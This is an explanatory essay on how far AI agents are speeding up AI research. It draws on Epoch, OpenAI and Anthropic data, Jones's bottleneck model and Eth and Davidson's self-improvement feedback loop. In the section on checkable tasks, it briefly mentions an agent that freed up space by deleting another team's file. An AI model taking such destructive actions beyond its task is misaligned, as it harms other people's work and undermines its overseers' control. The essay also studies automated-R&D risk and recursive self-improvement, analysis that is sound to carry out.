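Epoch AI's June 2026 taxonomy divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases and more than 60 tasks. Epoch modelled it on O*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. The O*NET entry closest to an AI researcher lists only 15 tasks, most of them too vague to show what AI has taken over.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would get better at arithmetic if its training data contained more worked solutions. Testing this involves all six phases. The last column gives the closest match in Brooks's terms.

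| Phase | In the arithmetic project | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Is the idea worth a week of work and a share of the company's chips? | Specification |
| Design | How many solutions to add, which models to train, which test to use | Specification and conceptual design |
| Build | Collect the solutions, remove any that appear in the test, write the training code | Mostly expression in code |
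| Run | Start the training runs, watch them, restart them when a chip fails | Mostly accidental work |
| Analyse | Did the solutions raise the score, or was it chance? Would a larger model benefit too? | Testing against the world |
| Communicate | Tell the team enough to decide whether to use the method | No direct counterpart |

The match is loose because the clinic's manager can answer most questions about reminders, but nobody can tell the researcher whether worked solutions help. The researcher has to train models to find out, so running and analysing experiments helps settle the specification for the next model. A training run that crashes because of a faulty chip is still an accidental difficulty.

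Epoch also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, which Epoch calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The ratings are Epoch's own judgement. Epoch split up any task whose parts AI might automate at very different times. It also went into more detail on tasks that require taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about those.

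A list of the tasks human researchers do may not describe what AI will need to do. Epoch's example is writing a memo to summarise results, which agents could skip if they had another way to share what they learned.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

In its September report, OpenAI used Epoch's taxonomy to classify the tokens (words or pieces of words) that its researchers' coding agents produced. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026 and had grown by August. Technical help and training-run monitoring also grew noticeably. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the tokens.

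Counting tokens understates the importance of planning. If an agent writes a 500-token plan and then 50,000 tokens of code, planning is about 1 percent of its output, even if the whole project depends on the plan. But OpenAI also says directly that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. A researcher who keeps four agents busy for 6.2 hours a day reaches that ratio. Before June, the agents' total running time was shorter than people's working time. The 3.1 figure measures running time, so an agent that spends a day stuck on a bug counts as much as one that spends it finishing an experiment. Use also varied widely between researchers. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, while the top tenth used more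 than $7,000.

OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Some interventions probably supplied a fact the researcher had left out of the request, and others pointed out a mistake in the code, but the figure doesn't separate the two.

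The success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If agents succeed at 40 tasks and fail at 30, with 30 unclear, the reported rate is 57 percent, but the true rate could be from 40 to 70 percent.

OpenAI also offers evidence that doesn't depend on an AI judge. Several teams held office hours for researchers who needed help with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions so it could work on other improvements. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels. Most of these problems presumably came from OpenAI's own tools, so agents were removing accidental difficulty. They saved time for both the researcher who was stuck and the person who would have helped.

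Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

### Unaided success on tasks of two to four hours

In OpenAI's November report, agents working without human help finished 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). OpenAI estimates that the figure was 23 percent in March. The rate varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the work of monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding for inference, which means running finished models for users.

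How much time this saves depends on how long people take to check the result. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected human time is

0.5 + 3 × (1 − p) hours

| Work | Success rate | Expected human time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.1 |
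| Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |
| Code that serves models | 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1 |

On these assumptions, delegating inference code saves time only if checking it takes less than 45 minutes. In practice, a failed attempt often contains something useful, which makes delegation more attractive, but a researcher may also overlook a failure that causes problems later.

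Researchers evidently think agents are worth using. By the November report, the median researcher's daily use had risen to $2,400 at list prices, about four times the August figure, and Udinmwen reports that some used as much as $23,000. List prices overstate what the computing costs OpenAI, and researchers don't pay for it themselves.

The November report measures output by lines of code changed, experiments run, and OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Only the index measures whether the models improved, but it also reflects growth in computing power.

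### Measurements at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier.

That is much higher than OpenAI's 46 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI groups them by how long they take, and an open-ended task can be short. Anthropic counts a session as a success if another Claude model judges that the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. The two companies' judges may differ in how strict they are.

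In September, Anthropic said that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If "leads" means the same as on Epoch's scale, people still supervise and approve that work. Such a percentage also depends on how one weights the tasks. If AI led 16 of 60 tasks, it would lead 27 percent of them, but those tasks might take up 10 percent of the hours.

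Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup. The task suits agents because they can rewrite the code, time it and try again as many times as needed.

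Staff surveys also report large gains. In March 2026, the median of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR (2026) seriously doubted an earlier Anthropic survey on model use because of its small sample and its coarse questions and their framing. Developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, so a median estimate of four times is weak evidence for any particular figure.

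Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The ports of Bun and the Copilot runtime were similar, in that the alternative was leaving the problem unfixed.

Epoch AI got a less impressive result in November 2026, when it tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to *Our latest work*. Epoch studies AI and doesn't train leading models, so its tasks may involve less code and more judgement than OpenAI's.

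### Agents as alignment researchers

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Two projects at Anthropic tested whether agents could do it largely by themselves.

In the first, published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97 percent. If the weak supervisor scored 60 on a test and the strong model scored 80, the humans' result would be 64.6 and the agents' 79.4. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing.

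The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, so they did the conceptual design. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which suggests that it was partly specific to the original setting.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, broader project, in which agents looked for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

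This result is harder to dismiss as luck or as a single convenient problem. The agents also did much more than turn other people's ideas into code, since their own ideas were better than the experts' by the study's measures. Part of their advantage may come from trying many methods and keeping the one that scores best. That is a real advantage, but it depends on a trustworthy score. For example, a model that has learned to avoid flattery in the test's style of question may still flatter people in other ways.

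Before the agents could start, somebody also had to specify how to measure deception as a number. Nobody has done this yet for many of the worries people have about AI.

### Choosing between research proposals

Research taste is harder to test, because a good choice of project may take months to produce results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) instead compared models' judgments with those of experts. They showed models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people.

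Random guessing on the 92 pairs would average 50 percent and score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time, so even the best model did barely better than a lucky guesser. Judging by the human score, people would disagree with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs, so the questions themselves are unsettled.

Newer models have not improved on this. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026), two newer models scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test has so few pairs that the below-chance score may be bad luck. But if taste improved along with coding and mathematics, the newer models should have scored visibly higher than the older ones.

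Models seem to do better at smaller choices. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher investigating a problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, took a detour that turned out badly. It showed various models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the person's step or the model's was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step better in 51 percent of the comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64 percent.

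Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A model could win many comparisons just by suggesting something different. The improvement between models is more informative, because every model was tested on the same moments. It suggests that AI is getting better at choices whose results appear within hours, but *TASTE* found no such progress on choices between whole projects.

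Outside AI companies, scientists already let AI influence what they study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. When exploring possible directions, the scientists often asked AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. They asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required greater expertise. If a scientist picks one of ten topics that AI suggested, the scientist has made the final choice, but AI has done some of the work of deciding. OpenAI's count of planning tokens covers only coding agents, so it would miss such a conversation in an ordinary chatbot.

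### Essential complexity or ease of checking

If AI removed only accidental complexity, it should do well at coding and operations and badly at conceptual work. The results only partly fit this prediction.

| Work | Mostly essential? | Can a program score the result? | How AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | No | Yes | 52-fold speedup, far beyond a person's 4-fold |
| Monitoring training runs | Partly | Often | 79% success |
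| Code that serves models | Disputable | Partly | 25% success |
| Finding methods to reduce measured alignment failures | Yes | Yes | Beat ideas from 28 researchers |
| Proving the Unique Games Conjecture | Yes | Yes | Succeeded |
| Choosing between research proposals | Yes | No | 60%, compared with 77% for people |

Whether a program can score the result explains most of these rows better. AI did well at conceptual work when it had a score or a proof checker, and badly when it had to rely on judgement. There are two likely reasons. AI companies train models partly by having them practise tasks and rewarding good results, which is much easier when a program can check the results. Agents can also use the score while they work by trying many ideas and discarding the bad ones.

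Neither explanation easily accounts for the results on code that serves models. Agents usually failed at this work, even though it is coding and a program can measure the code's speed and check its output. Some faults may appear only under heavy use by real customers, so a test before release would miss them. The code also has to fit particular chips and many other systems, which Brooks would have called essential difficulties, under the headings of complexity and conformity. Or researchers may give agents especially hard tasks of this kind. One success rate isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

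The two explanations also overlap, because deciding how to score a result is part of specifying it. Once somebody has defined sycophancy precisely enough to measure it, much of the specification is finished. The agents that then look for a remedy are doing conceptual design. The results therefore suggest that AI can now do some, but not all, of the work Brooks called essential in 1986. It can often do the design once the goal is clear, but it is much less reliable at choosing the goal.

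This line could move quickly. Companies could train models on old proposals whose results are now known, which would give a slow and noisy score for research taste. Researchers could also build tests for more of the things they care about. But a test that leaves out something important will reward agents for ignoring it, as when the agent freed up space by deleting another team's file.

### Which tasks people delegate and what companies publish

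The success rates from everyday work all depend on which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose a researcher has ten tasks, and an agent could do four of them. A researcher who knows the agent well might delegate five, including those four, and the success rate would be 80 percent. A year later, a better agent could do six of the ten, but the researcher, now more ambitious, delegates all ten, and the success rate falls to 60 percent.

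OpenAI says its researchers have delegated longer and higher-level tasks over time. The rise from 23 to 46 percent may therefore understate how much the agents improved, although grouping tasks by length corrects for some of this. But researchers have probably also learned to write clearer requests and avoid the kinds of task agents fail at.

The low share of planning may also be partly a choice. Researchers who enjoy choosing their own projects would keep doing so even if an agent chose slightly better.

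The companies decide which of these figures to publish. Publishing impressive results can help them sell AI agents, but it can also bring regulation or reveal something to competitors. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. Both versions may be honest, but a reader of the public one would have inferred a lower number.

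METR checked some of this from inside Anthropic. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

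The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. Without the newest of these, it was about 1.7 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR's conclusion applies only to capabilities on well-specified tasks, because benchmarks consist of tasks with clear answers. It therefore provides little evidence about whether models are getting better at choosing research projects.

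Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR and Anthropic interpreted some of the data differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

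Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

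## From faster coding to faster AI research

Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, but it doesn't follow that AI research will go several times faster. A sceptic can apply Brooks's reasoning to research:

1. Earlier programming tools removed accidental work and left the essential work to people.
2. AI coding is another tool of that kind.
3. AI research contains a lot of essential work.
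4. Therefore automating the coding will speed up AI research only modestly.

The history of programming largely supports the claim about earlier tools. AI research also contains a lot of essential work, such as deciding which questions to study, but that leaves open whether people or AI systems will do it. The weakest claim is that AI coding is another tool of the same kind, because agents now also propose hypotheses and design experiments. Even if all the premises were true, "modestly" could mean anything from a few percent to a severalfold gain.

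### A hundred hours of research

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of human work, divided among the six phases of Epoch's taxonomy. AI makes building 10 times faster, running experiments 4 times faster and analysing them 2 times faster, but doesn't help with the rest.

| Phase | Hours before | Speedup | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Design | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Build | 30 | 10 | 3 |
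| Run | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Analyse | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Communicate | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 2.1 | 48 |

The project goes about 2.1 times as fast. If AI helped only with building, it would take 73 hours, a speedup of 1.4. Deciding and designing used to take a quarter of the time and now take just over half. Making building instant would save only three more hours, while halving design time would save 7.5. If everything except deciding became instant, the project would take 10 hours, so the speedup could be at most tenfold.

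These shares are only illustrative. OpenAI's November report has some data on researchers' time, but according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), it tallies workweeks by research area, such as safety and alignment, not by phase. OpenAI calls the tally a proxy for where researchers directed their effort.

The speedups also vary a lot between tasks. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, many engineering and research tasks now take 3 to 10 times less human time, while others have sped up much less. People have responded by doing more of the tasks AI is good at, even when these are less valuable, and by taking on work they couldn't have done before.

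This makes it hard for researchers to estimate their own gains. Suppose a researcher still spends 30 of every 100 hours on building, but AI makes building ten times faster. That work would take 70 + 300 = 370 hours by hand, so the researcher might report a 3.7-fold gain. But the original project would go only 1.4 times as fast. The true gain is between the two, depending on how useful the extra code is. This may be one reason Anthropic's researchers gave such a high estimate when they compared their output with what they would have produced without AI.

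### Deep-learning frameworks

An earlier tool already spared AI researchers a great deal of coding. A neural network learns by adjusting a very large number of values called weights. To adjust them, the program needs the gradient, which describes how the network's error changes with each weight. Before the tool existed, a researcher who invented a new kind of network often had to work out its gradient by calculus, then write code to compute it efficiently on a graphics chip.

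Deep-learning frameworks such as Theano, TensorFlow (2015) and PyTorch (2017) compute gradients automatically from the researcher's description of the network, which is often a few dozen lines of code. The researcher still has to think of the network, so the work these frameworks removed was mostly accidental in Brooks's sense.

If coding had been the main limit on AI research, algorithmic progress should have sped up as frameworks spread. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites OpenAI's measurements of image recognition. The computing power needed to run a system of a given quality fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. The computing power needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a doubling about every 16 months. Progress was therefore no faster in the period that included more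 years of mature frameworks.

This is a weak test because the two series measure different things and an average can hide a change within the period. Efficiency would also have risen 44-fold in seven years if it had doubled every 23 months in the first half and every 11.5 months in the second, as it would if frameworks had doubled the rate of progress midway. The number of researchers and their computing power were also growing, while the easiest improvements were running out, so frameworks may have prevented a slowdown without this being visible in the data.

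The evidence for an acceleration in 2024 is clearer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and compared how well they predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the previous two years. It also reports that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

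That acceleration began before developers could hand whole tasks to coding agents, so it probably came from a new method rather than faster coding. This supports the sceptic's view that research depends more on ideas than on how quickly people can write code. A rise in benchmark scores alone does not show that AI is speeding up research, since a new training method could also raise them.

### What earlier tools could not do

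A table of speedups like the one above goes out of date quickly because AI coding tools have taken on new kinds of work, while a compiler gets better at the same job. The tools went from suggesting the next few lines of code in 2022 to running experiments in 2026.

Companies can also add programming labor by running more copies of an agent, which they could not do by installing more compilers. The extra copies are useful only if somebody can check and use their output and there are enough chips to run them.

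Self-improvement is the difference forecasters care about most, though earlier tools had a limited form of it. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates. When they improve it to produce faster programs, they can use it to translate its own source code, so the compiler itself runs faster. Translating it again gains nothing, because a person has to think of the next improvement. An AI system that could think of the next improvement would keep improving itself until further improvements became too hard to find.

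These differences weaken the analogy with programming tools, but research has had other powerful machines. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, notes that a computer takes a minute to do a regression calculation that would take Jones a lifetime by hand. Economics has not progressed nearly that much faster. Computers, telescopes and microscopes all far exceed what people can do unaided, but the rest of the research still took time.

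### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats research as a large number of tasks that either people or machines can do. The rate of progress depends on a type of average of the output r on every task:

R = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

θ determines how strong the bottlenecks are. If θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and enormous output on one task can make up for very little on another. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law, and the smallest outputs matter most. For example, suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1. If one output becomes infinite, the ordinary average does too, but the harmonic mean rises only from 1 to 2. Jones cites estimates for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a median θ of about −1.

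About a third of research spending in rich countries goes on things other than labour. Jones calculates that if machines did all the work this money pays for, and became infinitely good at it, research would progress 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the work would let research go 1.5 times as fast, and spending the freed third of the budget on people would multiply that by another 1.5. If AI could improve only half of the machine work, because the rest needs things like microscopes and buildings, research would progress 1.44 times as fast.

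AI can achieve much more by taking over tasks from people. If people keep a fraction ρ of their present tasks and AI is infinitely good at everything it does, the gain is

(3 / 2ρ)^(1 − 1/θ)

The last column of the table uses θ = −3, which corresponds to the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software production. Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Greatest gain if θ = −1 | Greatest gain if θ = −3 |
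|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 9 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 225 | 37 |

This supports the sceptic as long as AI takes over only coding. Even perfect AI would make research only a few times faster if it did a quarter of what people do now, but the same model allows enormous gains if AI does nearly everything. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them, and that a tenfold acceleration would require it to take over at least roughly half of people's tasks.

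Automating a wide range of tasks isn't enough by itself, however. In another of Jones's examples, machines already do half the tasks for a third of the budget. If they took over all the other tasks at the same productivity, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast.

These figures describe the immediate gain for a fixed budget. If each advance makes the next one harder, the long-run gain will be smaller. Jones expects AI to help most in fields such as mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and least in fields such as drug development, which need many experiments. AI research is somewhere between the two. Its experiments need no patients or laboratory animals, and an agent can start one by itself, but they use a lot of computing power.

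Data on science as a whole show little acceleration so far. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) finds only a subtle increase in the growth of scientific output, even though more than 40 percent of the computer science papers in its sample mention language models or something similar. This is weak evidence about AI companies, because papers take a long time to appear and many scientists started using agents only recently.

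### The software feedback loop

Jones's model takes the quality of AI as given. Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, ask what happens if AI improves itself. They imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research and development, while the number of chips stays the same. Better software would let those chips run more of these systems, or better ones, which would then improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each improvement takes more effort than the last.

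Eth and Davidson express the balance between these two forces as r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency quadrupled, or doubled twice, while cumulative effort doubled once, r was 2.

Suppose AI researchers have just doubled the efficiency of their software. They now do twice as much research per month. To double efficiency again, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes

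2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Months for each successive doubling | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Speeds up |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Stays steady |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Slows down |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. When r is 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so it must stop applying at some point. But even a few rapid doublings would matter a great deal.

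Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. They consider it plausible that the first AI systems able to automate all of AI research could create far more advanced ones within months, even without more chips.

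They also expect a large jump at the start, because soon after such systems exist, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Even if r were below 1, research would at first go much faster than it does now, but the pace would then decline.

The main weakness is that researchers made past improvements with the help of rapidly growing computing power for experiments. If some of the improvement came from the extra chips, software may improve more slowly once the number of chips stops growing.

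The loop also requires AI to do all the research. In the 100-hour project, if people still made the decisions and AI did everything else, the speedup could not exceed tenfold, however many AI researchers a company ran. Automating coding is therefore not enough to start the acceleration that Eth and Davidson describe.

### Whether computing power limits experiments

Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training models. If chips limit how many models a company can train, extra AI researchers may mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas.

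Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour includes both people and AI, and computing power means the chips used for research. If labour doubles and the number of chips stays the same, progress is 2^0.55 ≈ 1.5 times as fast. A hundred times as much labour makes progress about 12.6 times as fast, which is still an enormous change.

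By the same formula, a fixed number of chips can weaken the feedback loop. If doubling the efficiency of software doubles only the labour, research effort rises 1.5-fold instead of twofold, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8. But if the better software also halves the compute each experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Both inputs then double, and the threshold for r is again 1.

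Eth and Davidson rely on this second possibility, since better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. Whether it holds depends on how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can learn enough from a model of fixed size, experiments will need less compute as algorithms improve. If they have to test each idea on something close to the largest current model, and companies keep making those models larger, the compute needed for each experiment may never fall.

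Training time creates a similar trade-off. Suppose a company takes four months to train a model, and a new method makes training four times as efficient. The company could train an equally good model in one month, a somewhat better one in two, or a much better one in four. It can't get the full benefit in both speed and quality, so long training runs would slow the loop down without necessarily stopping it.

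More skilled labour can get more out of the same chips. If bugs ruin 20 of every 100 experiments and agents prevent half of those failures, the company gets 90 useful results instead of 80. Better research taste could help much more, because a researcher who can tell which ideas will fail doesn't have to test them. But agents have so far shown little progress at choosing between whole projects.

A survey in OpenAI's November report gives a rough idea of how much its researchers value chips. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its people, to keep the best coding agents. To make up for losing 40 percent of the people, agents must make the others about 1.7 times as productive. By Tadepalli's formula, agents would then make research 1.3 times as fast, while the answer about computing power implies only 1.2 times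 as fast. The two answers would agree if the exponent on computing power were about 0.6 instead of 0.45, so the researchers seem to think that chips matter somewhat more than the formula suggests. The question was hypothetical, and few people have practice making such a choice.

OpenAI also reported something like a natural experiment. On August 7, it restricted research on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to training experiments on those models fell by 59 percent, but OpenAI found that work on other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, as one would expect if chips were scarce, although the replacement experiments may have been less valuable.

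Extra chips also complicate the evidence that AI is already speeding up research. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and that accounting for this reduces AI's share to less than half. AI's share depends partly on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made them more useful, AI was indirectly responsible for some of their effect.

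*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports parts of both positions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of training compute have usually been too high. Better methods can therefore improve AI a great deal without enormous training runs, as Forethought's model requires. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A method that reduces the computing power needed for training may have taken many compute-intensive experiments to find.

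### Progress on tasks that a program can check

Narayanan gives a different reason to expect limits. In his July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he points out that companies could mean very different things by recursive self-improvement. At one extreme, a language model generates many small changes to its successor's design, and software tests them and keeps the ones that help. Narayanan considers this a glorified version of the search for better settings that researchers have automated for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the worldwide research community, which he estimates at hundreds of thousands of people.

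He expects AI to make large gains near the first extreme, because it is much better at tasks whose results a program can check. A program can measure a model's speed and efficiency, but nobody has a clear test for creativity. He suggests that people improve the way they represent a problem while working on it, sometimes overnight, and that current AI systems can't do this. He calls these ideas hypotheses that need evidence.

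One reply is that efficiency gains may be enough, because they drive Forethought's loop. AI that was good only at checkable improvements could still let the same chips run many more AI researchers. Companies can also check progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They can measure pretraining loss, which shows how well the model compresses text. Kaplan writes that researchers can use this loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Agents could try thousands of changes and keep those that reduce it.

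But pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills like solving science problems and writing code, so it wouldn't have reflected much of the progress that came from reasoning models. Agents that worked only on reducing the loss might perfect today's methods without finding the next major one.

Another reply is that checkable tasks can require creativity. Narayanan said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, with a few possible exceptions in narrow fields. In October, OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a construction that an expert on the problem didn't recognise. This is strong evidence against his view of AI creativity, but it fits his distinction between checkable tasks and others, because a computer could check the proof.

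The best test would use open-ended research that no program can score. Narayanan's group is working on a test that gives agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that researchers have studied but not yet published on. Those researchers, who have thought about the problem for months, then judge what the agents produce. Strong results would be much better evidence of research ability than another high benchmark score.

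### Forecasts

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. This is a goal for AI's capabilities, not a forecast of research speed. OpenAI expects research to speed up less than the growth in its code output and number of experiments would suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. It therefore accepts much of the sceptic's reasoning about the present, but expects AI to take over more than coding.

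According to EconoTimes, agents completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October, up from 13 percent in March. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Even completing every task of this length would not show that an agent can choose a project and work on it for months.

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mostly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. The project still expects AI to speed up research much more once it also has good research taste.

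| Position | How it differs from the sceptic | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2028 goal | Expects AI to become much more than a coding tool | In 2028, agents still need people to design and correct most projects |
| AI Futures Project | Agrees that coding alone isn't enough, but expects AI to gain research taste | AI gets no better at choosing projects as its coding improves |
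| Eth and Davidson | Expect a small gain to be unlikely once AI does all the research | Software progress slows sharply when research chips stop growing |
| Jones | Agrees if AI does only coding, but not if it takes over most tasks | AI takes over most tasks and research barely speeds up, or research speeds up tenfold from coding alone |
| Narayanan | Expects large gains on checkable tasks but not on creative ones | Experts judge agents' open-ended research to be as original as their own |

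Companies may also choose to go more slowly than AI would allow. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. In the summer, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release while it improved security. Eth and Davidson's analysis assumes business as usual, so slowdowns like these could delay an acceleration even if their estimate of r is right.
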